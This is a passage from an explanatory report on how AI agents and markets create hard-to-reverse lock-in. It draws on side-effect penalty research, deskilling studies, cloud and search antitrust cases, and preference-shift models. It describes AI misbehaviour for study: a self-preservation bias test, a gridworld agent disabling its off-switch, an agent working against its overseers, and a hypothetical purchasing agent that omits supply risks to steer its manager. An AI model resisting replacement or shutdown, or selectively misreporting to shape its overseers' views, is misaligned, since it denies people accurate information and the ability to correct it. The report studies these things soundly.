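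*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test for this problem in language models. The test gives a model the same replacement decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. An unbiased model would make the same choice both times, but a biased one invents drawbacks to switching when it is the system in use and dismisses them when it is the candidate. If the purchasing agent has this bias, its managers should not rely on its estimate of how hard it would be to replace.

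### How reversible steps add up

A simple calculation shows how a series of cheap, reversible steps can become expensive to undo. Call each place where the agent connects to another of the network's systems an integration. Suppose that replacing the agent costs 1 unit per integration, plus 0.1 for every link between two integrations, because someone has to check that the two still work together. If every integration links to every other, n integrations have n(n − 1)/2 links, and the total cost is

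C(n) = n + 0.1 × n(n − 1)/2

| Integrations | Links | Cost of removing only the newest | Cost of removing all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| 24 | 276 | 3.3 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 5.9 | 172.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10.9 | 595 |

Unwinding ten times as many integrations costs about 41 times as much. Suppose the network can spend at most 50 units on replacing the agent. Replacement would cost 48.3 units with 23 integrations and 51.6 with 24, so the agent's work as a whole becomes irreversible, for this network on this budget, when the agent adds the 24th. That integration is the same kind as the 23 before it and is easy to reverse on its own, at 3.3 units.

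The numbers are invented, and the steep rise depends on assuming that every integration links to every other. If each linked to only four others, 100 integrations would have 200 links and take 120 units to remove, so the total would grow only in proportion to the number of integrations. Real organisations presumably fall somewhere in between. An assessor who wants to know how quickly removal is getting harder should therefore count links as well as integrations.

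Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, are more optimistic about reversible steps. They distinguish actions that leave the world unchanged, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can only compensate for (such as by cancelling a ticket for a fee) and irreversible actions. They prove that irreversible actions can make it impossible for even the most capable agent to satisfy a user who changes the instructions halfway through. But they also hold that an agent can adapt to any such change with almost no extra effort if it has only read data or taken exactly reversible actions. That is plausible for their experiments, in which agents used simulated tools on tasks of 12 to 15 steps. It fails over two years, because an action becomes harder to reverse as other people and systems build on it.

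### What ratings of single actions miss

The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study amount to about 8,000 of its 998,481 tool calls. The calls were a random sample from the company's public API, which lets businesses connect their software to Claude. Claude read each call with the instructions and conversation before it, scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and estimated whether the action was reversible and whether a human was involved.

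Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in this method. Its staff could not read the underlying data, for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. Claude often overestimated human involvement. It also could not distinguish real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests. The sample consists of calls rather than customers, so it gives most weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a change more easily than in fields such as medicine.

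But even flawless ratings of single calls could not detect lock-in. Suppose the purchasing agent adds each of its 100 integrations with one call. A manager could have undone each call the day it was made, so a perfect rater would label all 100 reversible and report that 0% of the agent's actions were irreversible. The rater would report the same about a second agent that had connected 100 systems with no links between them. But unwinding takes 595 units for the purchasing agent and 100 for the second agent. No way of combining the labels could distinguish the two agents, because their labels are identical and they differ only in the links between their systems.

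The labels would also go out of date. Waghmare and Sufi's database table was easy to delete until someone added a row to it, and a rating made on the first day would not reflect that change. Even calls that only read information can close off options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents with "trap reads", which can rule out a change the agent needs to make later and cannot be undone within the task. A rater who assumes reading is harmless would miss these.

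*POLAR* (2026) presents a method for scoring a whole sequence of actions. A program searches for a reverse sequence and adds up what would still be lost. A step with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that can only be compensated for keeps part of it, and one that uses something up irreversibly scores zero. A step that is reversible only within some limit also scores zero once that limit no longer holds. This is closer to what an assessor of lock-in needs, but it covers only the agent's own actions, and much of the difficulty of reversal comes from what other people have since built or forgotten.

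Records would have to be much longer to help. Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, but 99.9% of turns there lasted about 45 minutes or less. The purchasing agent took two years to become indispensable. It might be more informative to switch an agent off for a week and see whether the staff can manage without it.

### Measures of lost options

Some AI researchers have tried to measure lost options directly, so that an agent can take them into account when it chooses what to do. They work in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The world is always in one of a set of possible states, and actions move it from one to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

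R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

d(s; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

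The agent's reward at each step then falls by β × d, where β sets how heavily lost options count against the task.

Suppose each state is defined only by which of four suppliers the hospital network uses, and it now uses A. Without the agent's changes, switching to any of the other three would have taken one month. With the changes, it takes twelve. If γ is 0.9 per month, the reachability of each alternative has fallen from 0.9 to 0.9^12, or about 0.28. Averaging the loss of 0.62 for these three states with zero loss for A gives a relative reachability penalty of about 0.46. But if γ is 1, the penalty is zero, because the network can still reach every supplier eventually. Without discounting, the penalty covers only options that have become impossible, so it excludes lock-in that makes switching slower.

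Turner and colleagues generalised the idea from states to goals and called the result attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted future reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

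Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. The auxiliary goals need not include what the designer really wanted. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that different goals tend to need the same things, so an action that damages one often damages many. Breaking a machine, for example, hinders every goal that requires something the machine could have made.

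Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the shortest route to the target pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability or AUP, it took the longer one.

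Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. The table shows whether each agent reached the best outcome.

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Rescues a vase without putting it back in danger | Lets a pallet reach a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
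| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The failures with the vase and the pallet come from the baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it treats changes made by other people as damage to prevent. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent takes a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own success. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only.

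The off-switch failures have other causes. An agent that avoids shutdown gains abilities compared with one that accepts it, so penalizing only losses does not discourage avoiding shutdown. The agent must also look far enough ahead. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when the comparison looks one step ahead, but 250 when disabling is compared with actual shutdown, using the discount factor from their experiments.

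These results are proofs of concept in tiny worlds, and the measures are hard to apply to a case like the hospital's for two reasons. First, doing nothing stops being a harmless baseline as dependence grows. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. By the second year the hospitals are in a similar position, because the shelves go empty if the agent does nothing. Second, both measures track what the agent can still achieve, but reversibility depends on what the staff can still do. The purchasing agent could perhaps switch suppliers within a day, but the staff could not.

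*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that a measure of change does not show whether the change is bad. For example, an agent running a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a reaction that produces less waste but more poison. The paper also warns that the useful range of λ can be narrow. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

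More recent work has adapted AUP to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. They also adjust λ automatically:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

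The loss is 1 if the last action caused a violation and 0 if it did not, α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so one violation offsets 19 safe actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate converges to at most α. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them.

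This is progress on choosing λ, but it suits harms that people can tolerate occasionally. The agent becomes more cautious only after a violation, which is too late if the violation is irreversible. And if no single action counts as a violation, as with the hospital's integrations, λ will keep falling while the dependence grows.

Developers use a different baseline when they train language models. They penalise a model for departing too far from a base policy, a model that only predicts text (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*). This compares the model with trusted behaviour instead of inaction, so it avoids the problem of the empty shelves. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the constraint can become unreliable for an advanced agent if the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. They thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to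 fail in exactly this way, though an experiment on a language model suggested that the result matters in practice.

### Institutions and values fixed for millions of years

In the most extreme version of lock-in, AI would keep an institution or a set of values in place for longer than any government has lasted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that this will be technically feasible once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some important feature of the long-term future will turn out. This includes human extinction, even though extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it.

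Finnveden and colleagues' argument has three premises. One is that people could preserve a detailed specification of values without losing information, by storing digital copies in many places and correcting errors automatically. The storage claim is hard to dispute, but a perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous when circumstances change, as disputes over old constitutions show. They respond that an institution could store whole minds, either AI systems or emulated humans, and ask them to judge new cases.

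The next premise is that AI systems would pursue those values faithfully. Past rulers depended on followers who had their own aims and eventually died, whereas AI systems could do all the work of an institution and need not age. One objection is that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a goal reliably. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but expect a solution given enough time and effort. They add that if AI keeps getting more capable without a solution, misaligned systems could end up permanently in charge. This last point shows that failure would not bring back ordinary politics, but it doesn't support the premise that AI systems would be faithful.

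Another objection is that systems that keep learning may drift from their original values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy for important decisions, or taking a majority vote among many copies. An institution could also ban the kinds of reasoning that might change its values, or halt technological progress, although they note that halting progress too early could leave the institution unable to survive. They concede that if all serious moral reasoning led to the same conclusions, an institution that allowed such reasoning could not keep values that conflicted with them.

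The remaining premise is that nothing from outside would disrupt the institution. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them, and could rebuild after natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues think it could then last for millions of years, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation. The paper mainly argues that such an institution is feasible. It says little about whether anyone would want one, or why the major powers would agree to something they could never change, so it gives an assessor no probability to enter in a risk matrix.

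The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), starting from the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over very long periods, with extinction as the main exception. In a summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, he lists developments that could occur within our lifetimes and prevent this: institutions enforced by AGI, the concentration of power across the world, large-scale space settlement, beings that never die, newly designed kinds of beings, and beings that can permanently alter themselves. He is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth steering.

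For present efforts to matter in the way MacAskill suggests, outcomes must persist and people must be able to predict which actions will make them better. The second condition seems harder to establish. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, one reader finds the arguments surprisingly robust but expects that many of the proposed interventions may have no effect.

In the extreme case, the institution would detect disturbances and correct them, just as the purchasing agent does when it moves its glove orders back. But the purchasing agent isn't dominant. A new manager, a regulator or a rival supplier can still disrupt it from outside, so it would probably persist only for a matter of years.

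## Entrenched infrastructure and consolidated market positions

How long the hospital network stays tied to its purchasing agent depends largely on switching costs, which are what a customer must spend or give up to leave. The system's vendor might create some of these costs by charging for record exports or requiring five-year contracts. The agent created others while pursuing its objective, for example by converting the stock records to its own format. Still others arise because staff adapt on their own to a tool that works.

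To separate these sources of lock-in, an assessor can imagine that the vendor cancels every fee and restrictive clause. Any obstacle to switching that would disappear came from the vendor's strategy, and any that would remain came from the system's actions or the customer's own adaptation. The difference affects reversibility because a regulator can order a company to drop a fee but cannot restore a buyer's lost knowledge of which suppliers are reliable. Most of the evidence so far concerns vendors' conduct and people's adaptation, with much less on AI systems that entrench themselves through their own optimization.

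### What has to change when a customer leaves

The earlier calculation counted the links between integrations, but the work of undoing them also differs in kind:

| What has adapted | What leaving requires | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data formats | Exporting, converting and checking the records | Technicians, if the vendor allows export |
| Code | Rewriting programs that use functions only this system offers | Software engineers |
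| Workflows | New routines for ordering, approvals and complaints | Managers and staff together |
| Human skill | Practice, retraining or hiring | The staff themselves, over time |

Money can speed up the first two considerably, since a hospital can hire more engineers. It helps less with skill, which people regain only by practising. The best evidence on skill comes from medicine.

### Endoscopists who got used to AI

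In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how this rate changed at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

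The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres had the AI to 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, which is higher than 22.4% but no better than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because routine AI use may have weakened the doctors' performance in the unaided comparison group.

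The study has serious limits. It compared two periods without randomisation, and the centres were much busier in the second, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total against 795. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the workload could explain the drop in the detection rate, and doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. The doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

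Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but dispute that it is necessarily a loss. Their letter replying to the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describes "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. In a response printed with the letter, the Polish team said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

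A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when endoscopists stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

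| Group | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, during the period of AI use | With AI | Unaided, after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | Not measured | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | Not measured | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial cannot confirm this, because it has no unaided colonoscopies from the period of AI use to show whether the doctors' skill dipped and recovered or never dipped.

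The Norwegian result is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and by then that whole group had gained a good deal of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

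*Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment in which people wrote with AI and then worked without it. Twenty minutes later, those who had been told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not. This suggests that how people use a tool affects how much they come to depend on it, though twenty minutes is too short to show a lasting loss.

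If the skill loss is real, a hospital could probably reverse it by scheduling days without AI. On those days, doctors would miss polyps that the AI would have helped them find, which for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors was a substantial number. If the experienced Norwegian doctors lost skill and regained it, they did so within months, because their final colonoscopies came on average about four months after the ones with AI. The software only marks polyps on a screen, so any dependence here came from doctors adapting to it, not from the software being optimized to make itself indispensable or from a vendor's contract.

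### What it costs to leave a cloud provider

The vendor's part in lock-in is easier to see in cloud computing. Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage, and many organisations now run most of their software on these services. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024.

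A low switching rate alone does not establish lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay, and customers praised the quality of these services. But the CMA also found that both companies had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that many customers thought the costs of switching outweighed the benefits. As an illustration, it calculated that if prices were 5% above a competitive level, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

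The inquiry identified several obstacles. Providers charged customers egress fees to move their data out. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charged certain customers of its own cloud. Both practices are vendor strategy. Providers' services also differ in their features and interfaces, so a customer who leaves has to rework its software, and its staff may not have skills that transfer. This obstacle is only partly vendor strategy, because the provider decides how unusual to make its services but the customer's engineers decide how heavily to build on them.

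The CMA cleared one common type of contract that ties customers to a provider, in which they agree to spend a certain amount in return for a discount, because rivals can profitably compete against these deals. It also said that AI had yet to materially change competition in cloud services. The evidence therefore shows how infrastructure becomes hard to leave, but it does not show that an optimizing system caused this.

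Later events came close to the thought experiment of a vendor that cancels its fees. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS and Microsoft agreed in March to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that by October both had dropped the fees and connected their data centres directly to Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers.

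Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, go further and describe ending egress fees as "benignly unproductive". It is too early to tell whether they are right. If switching stays below 1% a year now that the fees have gone, either the technical work of moving or customers' satisfaction with their current provider must explain most of the low rate. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

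Regulators have been slow. The CMA took over the UK inquiry in 2023 and spent two years on it. The law firm Steptoe notes that the inquiry ended with no remedies under the powers the CMA had used. The inquiry group instead recommended a further investigation under newer powers, and the CMA accepted voluntary changes eight months later. The European Union has moved somewhat faster, opening an investigation in November 2025 and reaching a preliminary view in June 2026. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission brought AWS and Microsoft's Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest platforms. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, reports that they have six months to comply with its rules on moving data and switching services, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Another EU law, the Data Act, abolishes switching fees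 from 2027, according to Tech Policy Press.

One customer with enough engineers might leave within the 180 days, but after more than three years, UK regulators have still not finished changing the conditions for every customer.

### Pricing software that learns not to compete

An optimizer can also strengthen a firm's market position, for example by setting prices that discourage rivals from competing. Suppose two petrol stations each sell half of the 10,000 litres a town buys every day, at a margin of 10 cents a litre. Each makes €500 a day. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents, it takes all the customers and makes €900 a day until the other matches it. After that, each makes €450.

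If the rival takes a week to notice, the cut brings in an extra €2,800, which the station then loses over 56 days at €50 a day. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the cut brings in less than €17, and the station loses that by the end of the day. A program that experiments with prices could learn that cutting them doesn't pay, even though neither owner has agreed to anything.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for this effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations with local competition raised their margins by about 9% after adopting, while stations with no competitor nearby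 did not. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did.

That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting or lower costs, which should also have helped stations with no competitors. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits software that was learning. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and did not see how it worked. Petrol is also an unusually favourable case, because German stations must report price changes to a public database almost immediately, so a program can track rivals' prices all day.

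Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to showing that a system's own optimization produced a market outcome. It is weaker evidence of lock-in, because either owner could switch the software off in an afternoon, and nothing in the study suggests that this gets harder with time. The high margins persist because neither owner wants to end them. Drivers cannot end them, and a competition authority may struggle to, because there may be no agreement to prosecute. Even if margins fell, refunding thousands of drivers a few cents a litre would be difficult.

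### Measuring the power to steer

A platform can also gain by influencing what people choose. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a way to measure this ability in *Performative Power*. In simplified notation, a firm's performative power is

P = the maximum, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what participant u does under the firm's present conduct, z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f, dist is the distance between the two, and E is the expected value.

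Suppose 100 hospital buyers choose glove suppliers from an online list, and the distance between two choices is 1 if the suppliers differ and 0 if they are the same. If the most influential reordering of the list would change 30 buyers' choices, the platform's performative power is 0.3. If buyers ignored the order and the platform could not influence them in any other way, its performative power would be zero. The platform could then profit from predicting buyers' choices more accurately, but not from changing them.

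Performative power can be estimated by experiment, which spares regulators from having to define a market and calculate shares of it before judging how powerful a firm is. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt did this for web search in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), using a browser extension that rearranged results at random for volunteers. When the top result was moved down the page, it lost a large share of its clicks.

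A high value does not show that anyone has been harmed, or that the harm would last. The platform in the example could restore the old order in a minute, and most of the 30 buyers might go back. But if the reordering lasted long enough for a supplier to lose its customers and close, restoring the list would not reopen the business. An assessor interested in reversibility would also need to measure how many choices return to what they were once the steering stops.

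### The attempt to undo Google's position in search

Data can also reinforce a market position. Users' clicks show which search results were useful, so the search engine with the most users has the most data for improving its results, which can attract more users. The US government's case against Google shows how this loop can combine with a vendor's contracts, and how hard the combination is to undo.

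In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google handled about 90% of US queries, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Users could change the default in about a minute, but most didn't. Mehta found that the exclusive contracts also kept rivals from getting enough queries to improve.

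His remedies decision in September 2025 addressed both sources of the lock-in, the contracts and the data. He prohibited exclusive deals covering Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI products Assistant and Gemini, and he ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. He refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban could have hurt the browser and phone makers that rely on the money. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year.

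When a court ends a contract, rivals still lack the improvements they would have made over the previous decade with more users. The data sharing is a substitute for that missed development. Nobody knows what the market would have looked like without the contracts, so it is hard to say what full restoration would mean.

The government sued Google in October 2020, and the court decided on remedies nearly five years later. The remedies are meant to last six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing they require, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Google's position was therefore close to irreversible for a rival search engine on any timescale the rival's investors would accept, though the government could partly reverse it over a decade or so.

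### Leaders that fell quickly

Dominant firms sometimes lose their position faster than a court could take it away. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. News Corporation bought the company behind MySpace, then a fast-growing social network, for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011. Nokia and MySpace both had many existing users, which should have protected them according to Arthur's model. That model includes only two fixed technologies and leaves out a newcomer good enough to outweigh the leader's head start.

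Something similar may be happening in search. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the Google case because companies such as OpenAI had become serious competitors, which older search engines never had. Partly for this reason, he was cautious about stronger remedies.

These examples are a good reason not to rate every dominant position as permanent. They are weaker evidence about how often dominance ends quickly, since people remember the firms that collapsed better than the ones that stayed dominant. Displacement also doesn't always restore competition. Nokia lost its lead, but two companies, Apple and Google, now supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones. An assessor should therefore say whether the harm is one firm's dominance or the lack of alternatives, which can continue after that firm loses its position.

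AI may also make it easier to switch providers. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching cloud provider, "at least to a degree". If that is right, a rival agent might convert the hospital network's records and rewrite its 100 integrations in weeks. The network would still have no experienced buyers, and unless it hired some, it would depend on the new agent as much as it had on the old one.

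## Altered preferences and beliefs

An AI agent that takes over a task can also change what the people around it want. Suppose Nadia, who manages supplies for the hospital network, used to insist on two suppliers for every essential item and would pay up to 5% more for them. For two years the purchasing agent has sent her a weekly summary. When a summary mentioned supply risks, she tended to override the next order, which raised costs, so the agent learned to leave the risks out and lead with the savings. Nadia now thinks a second supplier is a waste of money and would pay nothing extra for one.

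PocketOS was glad when Railway restored its database, but Nadia would sincerely turn down an offer to restore her old opinion. Preferences are the hardest case for a reversibility rating because the change also alters the person's view of whether undoing it would be good. Undoing it against her will could wrong her again, especially if doing so required the same selective reporting in the opposite direction.

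### Four baselines for one change of mind

An assessor has to decide what to compare Nadia's present preference with. Suppose the assessor somehow knows that managers in a similar network without an agent now pay up to 3% extra, because budgets have tightened everywhere. Suppose also that Nadia would settle on 4% if she saw the missing risk reports and had a month to think about them.

| Baseline | Extra she would pay for a second supplier | Change that counts against the agent |
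| --- | --- | --- |
| Her earlier preferences | 5% | 5 points |
| Her present preferences | Nothing | None |
| Her preferences if there had been no agent | 3% | 3 points |
| The preferences she would endorse on reflection | 4% | 4 points |

Her earlier preferences are the easiest to establish because her old orders record them. But in two years she may have learned, for instance, that both suppliers buy from the same factory. Using 5% as the baseline would count a change in her preferences that came from learning this as damage.

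Using a person's present preferences as the baseline has the advantage of taking her at her word. But the more completely an agent has changed her mind, the less harm the assessor will find.

Asking what the manager would have wanted without the agent separates the agent's influence from that of tighter budgets. The assessor can't observe this directly and needs a comparison group. The comparison only measures how far the agent moved her, not whether the other managers' preferences are a sound baseline, since they may have settled on 3% because a salesman persuaded them.

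Reflection comes closest to what matters, which is whether Nadia would keep her view if she knew how she had come to hold it. But her answer depends on who gives her the missing information and how they present it, and she might reach a different conclusion next month. An assessor probably needs two of these baselines, comparing her current preferences with those she would have had without the agent to measure its influence, and with those she would endorse on reflection to judge whether that influence harmed her.

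### Training a system to satisfy people who change

Developers face the same choice when they train an AI system to satisfy its users, because they have to score each outcome by what the user wants at a particular time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of doing this. They find that each one either risks encouraging influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

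In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He does not want them, so showing him the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so converting him yields a net gain at the third step.

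Scoring everything by Bob's starting preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system on fresh feedback may not help, because Bob may ask to stay as he is.

Serving someone's starting preferences can also lead them into a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him working as one.

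They also propose a stricter rule, that a system's conduct is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences that person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the rule. The agent's summaries to Nadia would fail it because her earlier self would object to the result, but honest advice that talked her out of a second supplier could fail for the same reason.

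An earlier simulation shows how much a score can depend on the baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modelled users whose tastes shifted with what they were shown by a recommender system, the software that picks items for a feed. They approximated the tastes users would have developed without the system by simulating a feed of random items. One recommender planned ahead to maximise engagement, and another optimised only for the user's next choice. A third planned ahead too, but its training also rewarded items that suited users' starting tastes and the tastes they would have developed under the random feed.

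| Tastes used to score the recommendations | Plans ahead | Considers only the next choice | Plans ahead, with the extra rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The first recommender did best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but the same recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes its users started with. The third recommender got about 30% less engagement than the first, and it scored high in the lower rows partly because the developers trained it on those scores. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward steering users, so the results are weak evidence of how often real recommenders do it. As a cautious reference point, they use a random feed, which influences users too, though it doesn't aim to. They warn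 against simply freezing tastes, since people routinely change their preferences.

### Beliefs that come back to the people who supplied them

A system can also unsettle or entrench the beliefs of a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn them again. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and they worry that a population could become confident of something false.

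Their formal model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which the AI builds from the users' own beliefs. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means full trust and 0 means none. Beliefs fail to converge on the truth if

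(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

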